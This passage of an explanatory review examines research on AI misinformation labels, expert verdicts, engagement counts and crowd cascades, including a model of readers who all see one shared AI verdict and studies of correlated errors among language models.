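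The coefficient for a correct AI is larger than the one for the expert in every experiment (0.72 against 0.27, 0.80 against 0.60, and 0.60 against 0.31). Lu and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced readers more than the expert did.

Comparing the coefficients for the AI and the expert understates the AI's lead because they have different baselines. Every thread had an expert, so the expert's coefficient compares a right expert with a wrong one, while the AI's coefficient compares a right AI with no AI. The third experiment allows a fairer comparison, since some readers saw wrong AI verdicts. Changing the AI from wrong to right raised the log odds by 1.62 (0.60 + 1.02), while the same change in the expert raised them by 0.31.

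The last two rows of the table are the most worrying for a platform. When the AI was wrong, a correct expert raised readers' accuracy only from 28% to 35%. Readers who had a mistaken expert and no AI reached 52%. Part of this gap may come from the headlines, since people may also misjudge the ones a model gets wrong. But when Lu and colleagues compared readers of the same headlines, a wrong AI verdict still lowered accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points.

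These results don't show that people generally trust AI over doctors. The researchers invented the expert verdicts and made half of them wrong, so always following the expert was no better than guessing. Participants didn't know this, but they may have sensed it, because in the AI groups the expert contradicted the AI half the time. The expert often contradicted most earlier readers too, since many of them had followed the AI. The expert also gave a one-word verdict with no reasons, and in two of the experiments the only credential was a claim by an anonymous person on a website for small paid tasks.

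The expert had more influence when participants believed the researchers had verified the degrees. The coefficient was 0.60, about twice as large as in the other two experiments. A doctor who explained why lemon juice doesn't stop a virus might have even more influence, but none of the experiments tested that.

Recent evidence suggests that a medical title can matter a good deal when a post has no AI label. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed 180 people health posts laid out like those on X. Participants found posts more credible when the sender's display name included "Dr." or "MD". Neither a profile mentioning a relevant medical background nor a link to a scientific source made a clear difference. Li and colleagues estimated that readers moved 18% of the way towards the sender's opinion when the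 name included "Dr.", and 0.3% when it had no title.

Li and colleagues call the effect small, but their figures imply a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations if the three groups were the same size. Most of their participants were in their twenties, and the medical title belonged to the person who posted the claim, not to a commenter. Their study still shows that a visible medical title can influence readers more than the weak expert effects in the 2025 experiments suggest. That influence also takes little effort to gain, since anyone can type "Dr." in front of a name.

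### How much of the AI's influence comes through other readers

Readers in the AI groups saw the AI's verdict and a list of people it had already influenced. In the first experiment, most earlier readers were right in about 48% of threads without the label and 65% with it.

To separate the AI's direct effect from its effect through that majority, Lu and colleagues added a term to their regression for whether the majority was right. The coefficient for a correct AI fell from 0.72 to 0.53 in the first experiment, from 0.80 to 0.67 in the second and from 0.60 to 0.31 in the third. So about a sixth to a half of the AI's effect passed through other readers, depending on the experiment. These shares are approximate because coefficients from two logistic regressions aren't strictly comparable.

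In the third experiment, with the majority held fixed, the coefficient for a correct AI was slightly smaller than the expert's (0.31 against 0.36). This doesn't show that the expert had more influence, because the comparison has the same flaw as before, and the difference between a wrong AI and a correct one was still 1.11.

The majority's verdict had the largest coefficient, between 1.17 and 1.88. In the first experiment, a reader who saw no AI label and a wrong expert verdict had a 29% chance of judging the headline correctly if most earlier readers were wrong, and a 67% chance if most were right. This comparison can't show how much readers copied one another, because the researchers assigned the labels and expert verdicts at random but couldn't do the same for the majority's verdict. If most people judge a headline correctly, it is probably an easy one, and the next reader would often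 have judged it correctly alone. For the same reason, the estimated share of the AI's effect that passes through other readers may be too high.

A careful reader would give less weight to people who agree with the AI, since they may only be repeating it. Lu and colleagues found signs that readers do this. In their first experiment, the coefficient for a correct majority was 1.99 without the AI and 1.25 when the AI agreed with it. In the other two experiments, the AI's agreement reduced the majority's coefficient by about a quarter. The researchers suggest that participants realised the label had influenced the others and discounted their verdicts.

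The results of the first two experiments have a simpler possible explanation. The AI was always right in them, so a correct majority always agreed with it. A label may simply add less when most earlier readers have already given the right answer, whatever participants thought about where those answers came from. The third experiment can, in principle, be used to distinguish this explanation from the one in which readers discount answers that echo the AI. A correct majority lost 0.53 when the AI agreed with it and 0.26 when the AI disagreed, and only the first drop was statistically significant. This pattern is consistent with readers discounting echoes, but the difference between the two drops may be due to chance.

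Lu and colleagues also tested whether participants discounted experts who agreed with the AI. They found a significant discount only for verified experts, and suggest that participants had lost trust in those experts after seeing them contradict the AI. But the estimate for verified experts (−0.32) is almost the same as the one for self-claimed experts in the first experiment (−0.31), so the result for verified experts may not need a separate explanation.

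### ChatGPT's verdicts and bias labels

A platform can also show a label from an institution instead of an expert's opinion. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines and their own likelihood of sharing them, each from 0 to 10. A control group saw no label. A second group saw labels from GroundNews, a service that classifies news coverage as left, centre or right, and a third saw the same labels reversed. A fourth saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline as "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate". Every headline also had a randomly chosen level of likes, shares and comments, from none to high.

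The results only partly support the title. On average, GroundNews labels raised perceived accuracy the most, with ChatGPT labels close behind. ChatGPT labels had the largest effect on willingness to share.

Average ratings are a poor test of ChatGPT's effect because "accurate" should raise a rating and "inaccurate" should lower it, so strong effects in opposite directions can cancel out. In the ChatGPT group, headlines with the "accurate" verdict did get the highest ratings and those with "inaccurate" the lowest, but people may have found the "accurate" headlines more believable to begin with. Comparing ratings of the same headlines with and without the verdict can show whether the verdict itself changed them. Hoq and colleagues report that such verdicts moved ratings in the expected direction, but they give no figures for this analysis.

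The larger difficulty is that bias labels describe political leaning, not accuracy. A story can be true or false whether it comes from a left-leaning newspaper or a balanced mix of outlets. Even the reversed GroundNews labels, which gave the wrong political leaning, raised perceived accuracy above the control group's. Perhaps any official-looking box beside a headline makes the headline seem more trustworthy. To learn whether an AI label influences readers more than an institution's, researchers would have to attribute the same verdict to each, as Seo and colleagues did in 2019 with fact-checkers and an algorithm.

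Hoq and colleagues also don't separate true headlines from false ones. A label that raises perceived accuracy helps readers only if the headline is true, so we can't tell from their results whether either label improved anyone's judgement. They did find that ChatGPT's influence varied less with readers' politics than the GroundNews labels' influence did, and that both had more influence than likes.

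### Why likes matter in some experiments and not in others

Likes, shares and comment counts had no statistically significant effect on perceived accuracy in Hoq and colleagues' experiment (p = 0.19). Their effect on willingness to share was closer to significance (p = 0.069) but explained only about 0.03% of the variation in ratings. This null result is fairly precise because it is based on about 21,000 ratings.

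Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation*, seem to have found the opposite. They analysed 19 months of play in Fakey, an online game that imitates a social media feed. About 8,600 players saw real articles, half from mainstream outlets and half from sites with a record of publishing misinformation. Each article had a random count of likes and shares, up to a million. Players could share, like, fact-check or skip each article, and earned points for sharing or liking mainstream ones and fact-checking the others.

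For articles from the unreliable sites, the count had a correlation of 0.97 with the rate of liking or sharing and −0.97 with fact-checking. For mainstream articles, the correlations were weaker, at 0.66 and −0.62.

The correlation of 0.97 measures how consistently sharing rose with the count, not how much it rose. Avram and colleagues sorted the articles into about seven groups by count, calculated an average for each group, and used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the averages. If sharing rose by just a tenth of a percentage point from each group to the next, the correlation would still be 1.

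The game gives good evidence that high counts encourage sharing, but weaker evidence that counts matter most for unreliable sources. When the researchers compared rates player by player, the count clearly affected the rates for both kinds of article. For fact-checking, the test statistic was larger for mainstream articles (576) than for unreliable ones (214).

Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *How many others have shared this?*, avoided some of the game's oddities by giving 628 Americans a simulated feed of 120 posts and asking them to browse as they usually would. Some participants saw random numbers of likes and shares on each post, and a control group saw no numbers. Higher counts made people more likely to share a post. According to the fitted model, participants shared about 5.4% of posts that showed zero earlier shares and 6.8% of posts that showed six. The effect was about the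 same for true and false news.

People who saw the counts shared about as much news as the control group, for whom the counts were hidden, but more of what they shared was true. The difference between their sharing rates for true and false news was about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 in the control group. Epstein and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the counts made people pay more attention to the feed. Avram and colleagues had no group without counts, so they couldn't have found such an effect.

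These results conflict less than they appear to. An increase from 5.4% to 6.8% is about 0.06 standard deviations, which is close to the smallest effect that Hoq and colleagues could reliably have detected. Their result for sharing narrowly missed statistical significance, which is compatible with a real effect slightly smaller than that. Their analysis also combined all four groups, three of which had a label beside the counts. If a label draws attention away from likes, combining the groups would have diluted any effect among people without a label.

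The tasks differed too. Fakey's players were trying to score points by telling good sources from bad, and an unsure player might reasonably have used a high count as a clue. Epstein and colleagues also point out that the game had a fact-check button under every article, which kept reminding players to think about accuracy. They believe this explains why Avram and colleagues found a stronger effect for unreliable sources while their own study found no difference. They may be right, although the gap between the two studies is smaller in the player-by-player results.

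The like and share counts also differed greatly between the two studies. About 3% of the articles in Fakey showed more than 100,000 likes and shares, while a typical post in Epstein and colleagues' feed seems to have had about 20 likes and one or two shares. Neither study shows what happens when a count looks wrong for the post, such as a million likes on a routine local story.

### What a like tells the next reader

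The most useful explanation is that people can infer what someone believes less clearly from a like than from a comment such as "real" under the lemon-water post.

In an experiment with 7,788 people, reported in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (Traberg, Harjani and colleagues, 2024), participants judged false headlines with many likes, retweets and comments no more reliable than those with few. In a second experiment with 628 people, these counts also had no effect on participants' estimates of how many others believed the headlines.

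In a third experiment, with 730 people, some saw what percentage of earlier participants had judged each headline reliable. They estimated that 61% of the public believed the false headlines when earlier participants had mostly believed them, and 32% when earlier participants had mostly rejected them. Compared with a control group, people found false headlines more reliable when others had believed them, but no less reliable when others had rejected them.

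Traberg and colleagues conclude that other people's reactions affect belief only when they change a reader's idea of what most people think. Their evidence for this link is partly correlational, and someone who believes a headline may assume that others believe it too. But their conclusion fits other findings. Verdicts swayed readers in Lu and colleagues' experiments, and likes did little to raise perceived accuracy in Hoq and colleagues'. Even if they are right, likes could still affect sharing, because people may share a popular post without caring much whether it is true.

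Likes sometimes change beliefs. *Do Bandwagon Cues Affect Credibility Perceptions?* (Wang, Chu and Huang, 2023) combined 161 results from 41 studies of likes and similar cues and found a small positive effect on credibility. The effect was larger for marketing messages than for other topics, which may help explain why Hoq and colleagues found no effect with political headlines. It was also larger when the source was not an expert, so likes may matter more when a stranger makes a health claim than when a doctor does.

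*The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects* reports a test in which 82 people judged statements in Instagram-style posts. They were less likely to call a statement true if the post had few likes. For statements they hadn't seen before, the modeled probability of a "true" answer fell from about 57% to 49%. Having seen the statement before had a much larger effect, multiplying the odds of a "true" answer by about six. If likes cause a post to appear in more feeds, they may affect belief mainly by exposing people to the claim repeatedly.

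Both teams that found an effect on sharing propose changing how platforms display counts. Avram and colleagues suggest hiding counts or making them less visible on certain posts, and warn that fake accounts can inflate a count until real people begin adding to it. Epstein and colleagues suggest showing artificially low counts on poor-quality posts, though they acknowledge that people might then stop believing the numbers. The platform would also have to decide which posts were poor quality. If a machine decided, a mistaken flag would limit the spread of a true post, and readers would see no label to dispute.

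Lu and colleagues propose showing how many readers agree with the AI's verdict. This count would probably persuade people more than likes do, because it reports what others believe. But readers in their third experiment followed the AI about as closely when it was wrong as when it was right, so a mistaken label would collect many agreements, mostly from people who had read the label first.

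## A model of a crowd that sees one shared AI verdict

The sequences in the 2022 experiments stopped at about eleven readers, but thousands of people may judge a popular post. In their 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out where a longer sequence would end up. They start from the standard model of information cascades, which also describes the urn experiment, and add an AI verdict that every reader sees.

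### Putting the evidence on one scale

In the model, a story is equally likely to be real or fake, and readers judge it one after another, each trying to be right. A reader's private impression is right with probability *q* and is independent of everyone else's. All readers see the same AI verdict, which is right with probability α. Each reader also sees all the earlier readers' judgments, but not the impressions behind them.

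Naive Bayes multiplied the odds by a ratio for each word. Readers in this model do the same with each piece of evidence, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A signal that is right with probability *x* has the weight

*L*(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

An impression that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. An AI verdict has a weight of 0.41 if the AI is right 60% of the time, and 1.73 if it is right 85% of the time.

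Let *P* be the total weight of the public evidence, which is the AI verdict plus whatever the earlier readers' verdicts reveal. Evidence for the AI's answer counts as positive and evidence against it as negative. A reader adds *L*(*q*) to *P* if her own impression agrees with the AI and subtracts it if not. She posts the AI's answer if the result is above zero.

Her impression can change her verdict only while *P* lies between −*L*(*q*) and *L*(*q*). Once *P* reaches either limit, she posts the same verdict whatever she privately thinks. The next reader knows this and learns nothing from her verdict, so *P* stays where it is and the crowd has locked in. (If a reader's evidence balances exactly, Lu and colleagues assume that she sides with the public evidence.)

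### The Gateway

The first reader sees no earlier verdicts, so *P* is *L*(α). If α is at least *q*, *P* reaches the limit and she repeats the AI's verdict. Lu and colleagues call this the Gateway condition.

Suppose the AI behind the lemon-water label is right 85% of the time and readers' impressions are right 70% of the time. The first reader thinks the claim sounds real. Measured in log-odds, her impression counts 0.85 towards "real" and the label counts 1.73 towards "fake", so she posts "fake". The second reader can work out that she would have posted "fake" whatever her impression was, so he learns nothing from her post. The label outweighs his own impression too, so he also posts "fake", as does every later reader.

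Preservation, the chance that the crowd ends up right when the AI is right, is therefore 1. Correction, the chance that it ends up right when the AI is wrong, is 0. None of the readers reasons badly, since each is right 85% of the time by following the AI, compared with 70% if she trusted her own impression.

If the label shows a calibrated score, the Gateway applies to each post separately. Suppose readers' private impressions are right 70% of the time. If the label gives a 0.75 probability that a post is false, every reader will judge it false from the start, whatever their own impression. At 0.65, private impressions can still affect readers' judgments.

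### Below the Gateway

If α is less than *q*, the first reader posts her own impression. If her impression agrees with the AI, *P* rises to *L*(α) + *L*(*q*), which is past the limit, so the crowd locks in on the AI's answer. If it disagrees, *P* falls to *L*(α) − *L*(*q*), which is slightly against the AI but not enough to outweigh the next reader's impression.

The second reader then posts his own impression too. If he also disagrees with the AI, the crowd locks in against it. If he agrees, he cancels out the first reader and *P* returns to its starting point. The crowd can therefore be in only two states before it locks in:

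| State | Public evidence for the AI's answer | Next reader's impression agrees with the AI | Next reader's impression disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *L*(α) | Crowd locks in with the AI | Move to "one dissent" |
| One dissent | *L*(α) − *L*(*q*) | Back to "start" | Crowd locks in against the AI |

Let *p* be the chance that an impression agrees with the AI, and *u* the chance that a crowd at the start ends up with the AI. It gets there at once with probability *p*. Otherwise it needs a dissent followed by an agreement, which brings it back to the start:

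*u* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *p* × *u*

*u* = *p* / (1 − *p* + *p*²)

When the AI is right, an impression agrees with it with probability *q*, so preservation is *q* / (1 − *q* + *q*²). When the AI is wrong, an impression agrees with it with probability 1 − *q*, so the crowd follows the AI with probability (1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* + *q*²) and otherwise overturns it. Correction is therefore *q*² / (1 − *q* + *q*²). At *q* = 0.7, preservation is 0.886 and correction is 0.620.

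The AI's accuracy appears in neither formula, so with these readers, an AI that is right 51% of the time gives the same preservation and correction as one that is right 69% of the time. The better AI helps only by being right more often at the start. As a result, a small improvement in the AI can make the crowd less accurate at the Gateway. With a 69% accurate AI, the crowd ends up right 80% of the time (0.69 × 0.886 + 0.31 × 0.620). With a 71% accurate AI, the crowd copies the AI and is right 71% of the time, a drop of 9 points.

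### When the crowd should follow

A crowd that copies the AI is right with probability α. A crowd that treats the AI's verdict as weaker than a private impression, and so keeps learning from its members, is right with probability

(α*q* + (1 − α)*q*²) / (1 − *q* + *q*²)

Setting α greater than this expression and simplifying gives

α / (1 − α) > (*q* / (1 − *q*))²

At *q* = 0.7, the right-hand side is (7/3)², or about 5.4, so copying is better only if the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time.

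The square arises because it takes two dissenting impressions in a row to overturn the AI. The crowd therefore gains from copying only if the AI's verdict is stronger evidence than two impressions combined, whereas a single reader gains from following it as soon as it is stronger than one. When the AI is between 70% and 84.5% accurate, each reader is right to follow it, but the crowd is less accurate as a result. If the AI is 75% accurate, for example, a crowd of followers is right 75% of the time, while a crowd that underrates the AI is right 82% of the time.

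The balance depends heavily on how much readers know:

| Accuracy of private impressions | Preservation below the Gateway | Correction below the Gateway | AI accuracy above which copying is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.5% | 0.686 | 0.354 | 53.0% |
| 60% | 0.789 | 0.474 | 69.2% |
| 70% | 0.886 | 0.620 | 84.5% |
| 80% | 0.952 | 0.762 | 94.1% |

Lu and colleagues use 70% in nearly all their examples. In the 2022 experiment, participants' impressions were 51.5% accurate and their AI was 75% accurate, so they would have done best by copying the AI.

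The thresholds in the table apply when a lost correction and a lost preservation are equally bad. If a lost correction is twice as bad, and readers' own impressions are accurate 70% of the time, the AI must be right 91.6% of the time before the crowd should copy it.

They also assume that half of all stories are fake. On a feed where 5% of posts are false, a reader who knew this would start with odds of 19 to 1 that any post was real. If a post also looked real to her, the odds would rise to 19 × 7/3, or about 44 to 1, and a "false" label would change her mind only if the AI were right at least 97.8% of the time. She would ignore a "false" label from an 85% accurate AI even if the post looked false to her, which is sensible because most of the posts that AI labeled "false" on such a feed would be real.

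Readers rarely know how accurate an AI is, so the Gateway depends on the accuracy they believe it has. Lu and colleagues simulated readers who overrated an AI that was right 55% of the time. The crowd's accuracy fell from about 77% to 55%, which is worse than without a label (70% if an undecided reader follows the person before her, and 75% if she tosses a coin). Underrating a good AI does less harm. By the formula above, a crowd that underrates a 95% accurate AI is right 87% of the time. Overrating seems a real danger, because readers in the 2025 experiments followed a 55% accurate AI at least as closely as an 80% accurate one.

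### What a large majority is worth

Suppose ten readers in a row call the lemon-water post fake. If they judged independently and were each right 70% of the time, the odds that it is fake would be (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. But if an 85% accurate AI labelled the post first, the model's readers would all copy its label, and the odds would be the AI's own, 5.7 to 1. Another hundred readers would not change those odds, but they would make the crowd look far more certain to someone who assumed they judged independently.

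A crowd below the Gateway contains only a little human evidence. At *q* = 0.7, it locks in after an average of 1.6 readers when the AI is right and 2.2 when it is wrong, and everyone after that repeats what came before. If a 60% accurate AI labels the post and the crowd agrees, the odds that the label is right are 3.5 to 1, however many people have posted.

As the urn experiment showed, a crowd can mislead in this way without any AI, by repeating the impressions of its first members. Above the Gateway, readers repeat the AI's verdict instead, and none of their own impressions enter the record. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms tell people when a majority formed under an AI label.

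### How real readers weigh the label

The thread under the lemon-water post could not occur in this model. The post is labeled "likely false", and its readers reply "fake", "fake" and "real", in that order. In the model, once the first reader has agreed with the AI that a post is false, no later reader would reply "real". Actual readers are less consistent, so Lu and colleagues reanalyzed the data from the 2022 experiment to see how far readers depart from the model.

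In that experiment, one AI verdict was worth about 18 impressions, so fully rational readers would have copied it every time. But only about 65% of first readers posted the AI's answer, and the rate stayed between 56% and 71% at every later position. All eleven readers agreed with the AI in 4.4% of early-label sequences and 11.9% of late-label sequences.

The researchers then estimated the weights people seemed to use, with a logistic regression of the form

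log odds of posting "real" = constant + *w*₁ × AI verdict + *w*₂ × own first verdict + *w*₃ × (earlier "real" verdicts − earlier "fake" verdicts)

The AI verdict and the reader's first verdict each count as +1 for "real" and −1 for "fake". Only the ratios between the weights are meaningful, because all the weights are smaller for a noisier reader.

In the late-label group, the AI's verdict had 0.49 times the weight of the reader's own first verdict (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67), so the average reader was below the Gateway. It weighed as much as about 3.5 earlier readers' verdicts in the late-label group and about 6.1 in the early-label group.

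The figure of 0.49 may understate the AI's influence on a platform, because late-label participants had just committed to a first verdict, which people scrolling through a feed rarely do. The early-label group is closer to ordinary browsing, but the ratio can't be estimated for that group because the label had already affected the first verdict.

Lu and colleagues take the rise from 3.5 to 6.1 as a sign that an early label anchors people more firmly. But people who saw the label first may mainly have paid less attention to one another. The AI's weight was similar in the two groups (0.47 early and 0.42 late), while the weight of earlier readers' verdicts was clearly lower with the early label (1.41 against 2.18). Differences in noise between the groups make this explanation uncertain too.

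A group's average can hide the fact that its members fall on both sides of the Gateway. When the researchers sorted the late-label participants into types, about 46% gave the AI roughly 0.3 times the weight of their own impression, and about 20% gave it at least equal weight, averaging 1.8 times. The other 34% fit neither type clearly. The 20% represents about 35 of roughly 180 people, each of whom made about ten judgements, so the true share could be quite different. No type comparable to this 20% appeared in the unlabelled group, where nobody seemed ready to drop an impression because one stranger disagreed.

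The model's formulas nevertheless come close to the crowds' final results in the experiment. At *q* = 0.515, a crowd below the Gateway should be right 69% of the time when the AI is right and 35% of the time when the AI is wrong. The labelled majorities were right 71% of the time when the AI was right, and 33% or 38% of the time when it was wrong, depending on when the label appeared. This agreement is weak evidence for the model, because the formulas give about two-thirds and one-third for any readers who are close to guessing, and the crowds did not lock in as the model requires.

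The model's weakest assumption seems to be that readers' impressions are independent. About a third of the labelled crowds went against the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and which crowds did so depended strongly on the story. A true headline that sounds absurd will seem false to most people, so two dissenters in a row may share the same misconception. The crowd is then less able to correct the AI than the formula implies.

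Crowds that know more than the AI seem to be little influenced by it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what language models would have predicted, but the movement of both towards the truth explained this. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models tested, which would put them below the Gateway. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it would probably have missed a small one.

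### Calling an expert when agreement is slow

Below the Gateway, a crowd takes slightly longer to agree when the AI is wrong. Lu and colleagues propose sending a post to an expert when agreement is slow, and they assume the expert is always right. In their simulations, this raised preservation to 1 and correction to about 0.7 among readers who were still learning from one another.

A crowd's slowness to decide is only weak evidence about whether the AI is right. For a crowd to be undecided after two readers, the first must disagree with the AI and the second must agree. The chance of this is *q*(1 − *q*), or 21% at *q* = 0.7, whether the AI is right or wrong, so indecision at that point is no evidence either way. If the crowd is still undecided after three readers, that shows only that the third disagreed with the AI.

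The simulated result matches a simple rule, which is to call the expert whenever the first reader disagrees with the AI. The first reader disagrees on 30% of the posts the AI gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong, so the rule keeps every correct verdict and catches 70% of the errors. With a 60% accurate AI, the expert would have to check 46% of posts, and the crowd would end up right 88% of the time. Sending the expert a random 46% of posts would give the same 88%.

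The rule does better with an accurate AI that readers underrate. If the AI is 85% accurate, the expert checks 36% of posts and the crowd is right 95.5% of the time, compared with about 90% if the platform picks the same number of posts at random. But the alarm fails above the Gateway, where the label is most dangerous, because everyone agrees at once and nobody calls the expert. In a simulated crowd where 40% of readers overrated an 85% accurate AI, the alarm went off for only 13% of posts, and correction rose only from 0.19 to 0.31.

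A platform could also delay the label until some readers have posted. In the model, everyone who arrives after a strong label follows it, but if the label comes after the halfway point, the majority shown under the post still reflects the people who came before it. Lu and colleagues consider a late strong label worse than a weak label shown from the start for both preservation and correction, as measured by that visible majority. Their formulas support this for preservation but not for correction. At *q* = 0.7, the visible majority under a very late label is right with probability 0.7 whatever the AI's verdict, while the weak label gives 0.886 for preservation and 0.620 for correction.

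### A different AI for each reader

Giving each reader a verdict from a different AI was the most effective remedy in the simulations. A mistake by one AI then reaches one reader instead of all of them. In a crowd of 60 readers who overrated an 85% accurate AI, separate verdicts raised correction from 0 to about 0.97 without reducing preservation. In the mixed crowd, they raised overall accuracy from 85% to 99% with 85% accurate AIs, and from 77% to 88% with 60% accurate ones.

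These gains depend on each reader's AI making mistakes independently of the others. A platform with such AIs would hardly need the crowd, because it could show everyone the AIs' majority verdict. If five independent AIs are each right 85% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. So the simulation mostly shows the value of having many independent AIs, which platforms may not be able to get.

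Running the same model repeatedly corrects few of its mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 300 real claims with fixed sets of evidence and asked it about each claim five times, changing the order of the evidence. The majority answer was right on 196 claims, compared with 186 for a single answer, and the mistakes were mostly the same.

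### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of its 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

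When the only labels are "true" and "false", two models that are both wrong about a post always give the same answer. The correlation between their errors measures whether they tend to be wrong about the same posts. The correction for linked verdicts in the 2022 experiment applies to models too. If their average error correlation is ρ, even an unlimited number of models provides only about as much information as 1/ρ independent ones, so adding models soon stops helping.

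*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two chatbot responses. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. Even an unlimited number of models with errors this correlated would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

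Results are similar on tasks closer to fact-checking than judging chatbot responses is. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which resembles comparing a claim with evidence. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent models would almost always have been right.

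On the real claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used, the two most similar models were from different families, Qwen and Gemma. They were wrong on the same 124 of the 300 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. They agreed more than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Much of their agreement came from claims where both larger models answered that there was not enough information, though human fact-checkers thought there was. To readers, such errors would appear as missing labels.

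Shared errors limit how much it helps to give readers labels from different AIs. As a rough illustration, suppose each AI is 85% accurate, and that on 56% of posts the AIs are all right or all wrong together, while on the rest they err independently. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.56. Even if a crowd perfectly pooled the verdicts of an unlimited number of such AIs, its accuracy could not exceed 0.56 × 85% + 0.44 × 100%, or about 92%. This is better than 85%, but every AI would be wrong on the other 8% of posts, and giving readers different labels would not correct those errors.

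Adding weaker models can make the errors more varied. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the group was equivalent to 3.8 independent models, twice as many as the leading six alone. On one of their two datasets, though, the larger group's majority vote was right slightly less often than the majority vote of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%). A platform would also have to give some readers verdicts from models it knew were worse.

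The chatbots on X look more independent than the laboratory results suggest. If two checkers were each right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, they would contradict each other on 25.5% of posts. *@Grok Is This True?* found that Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other on only 13.6%, which would imply an error correlation of about 0.47 if both were 85% accurate. The comparison is loose because the bots may be less accurate and sometimes gave in-between ratings. They also search the web separately, which could make their errors less alike than those of models reading the same evidence.

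People are probably a better source of independent judgement than additional models. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites earlier work in which the correlation among human forecasters was 0.1 to 0.3.

### The cost of contradictory labels

If each reader's label comes from a different AI, a reader will eventually comment that her label is "likely true" while a friend's is "likely false". The simulations leave this out because their readers see one another's verdicts but never one another's labels.

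Experiments that show people several AI verdicts at once suggest that disagreement among the AIs makes people more cautious but not more accurate. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people relied more on a panel of three AIs when all three agreed. When the AIs disagreed, people were less willing to follow the majority, but their decisions did not necessarily improve. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help readily switched to an answer the AIs agreed on and benefited from doing so. They rejected correct advice more often when the AIs disagreed.

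Disagreement between AIs could warn readers that a verdict may be wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied advice from an AI system that combined several kinds of input. Disagreement between the system's parts appeared to help identify its errors, but showing people this disagreement did not change their decisions. Showing them agreement did make them follow the advice more. If models tend to make the same errors, people will trust their agreement more than they should.

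Contradiction can also damage trust in the source. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports that people trusted a scientist less when the person who disagreed had relevant expertise than when that person was an expert in another field (d = 0.39). Two AI labels on the same platform would seem equally qualified, so readers could not easily dismiss one of them.

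Tentative wording might limit the damage. In a trial reported in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, people read either a confident or a more tentative government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. The two groups trusted the speaker equally at first. After reading conflicting information, those who had seen the confident version trusted the speaker less (d = 0.34). By the same reasoning, readers who see a label contradicted should lose less trust in it if it said "likely false" rather than "false".

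Some readers on X already see different AI verdicts because they choose which bot to ask. Republicans tend to ask Grok and Democrats Perplexity. In the simulations, each reader's verdict is an independent draw, so any sequence of readers gets a mix of right and wrong labels. But when people sort themselves by bot, everyone in a group can get the same wrong label, and each group becomes a smaller crowd with its own shared verdict.

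## Whether labels reduce the sharing of false posts

In the 2022 and 2025 experiments by Lu and colleagues, AI labels changed readers' judgments of whether posts were true more reliably than their willingness to share them. This matters to a platform because false posts spread when readers share them, whether or not those readers believe them.

### Why a changed belief need not change sharing

People may share a post without thinking about whether it is true. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2019) asked 1,015 people about political headlines. Some judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would consider sharing it. One false headline reported the arrest of over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 15.7% of Republicans rated it accurate, but 51.1% said they would consider sharing it.

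That gap doesn't prove inattention, since people might share headlines they know are false. Epstein and colleagues cite better evidence from experiments in which asking people about accuracy made them less likely to share items they could recognise as false. People who didn't care about accuracy would have had no reason to change. If inattention is the main problem, a label could reduce sharing without changing anyone's beliefs, by reminding readers to consider whether the post is true.

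Others share to amuse their friends. In a 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues, socialising was the main reason people gave for wanting to share headlines. NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* (2020) reports that the most common reason for wanting to share fake stories was that they were funny. A warning that a funny story is untrue gives these people little reason to stop. But half of the untrue headlines in the experiment were satire, so some participants may have recognised a joke and wanted to share it as one.

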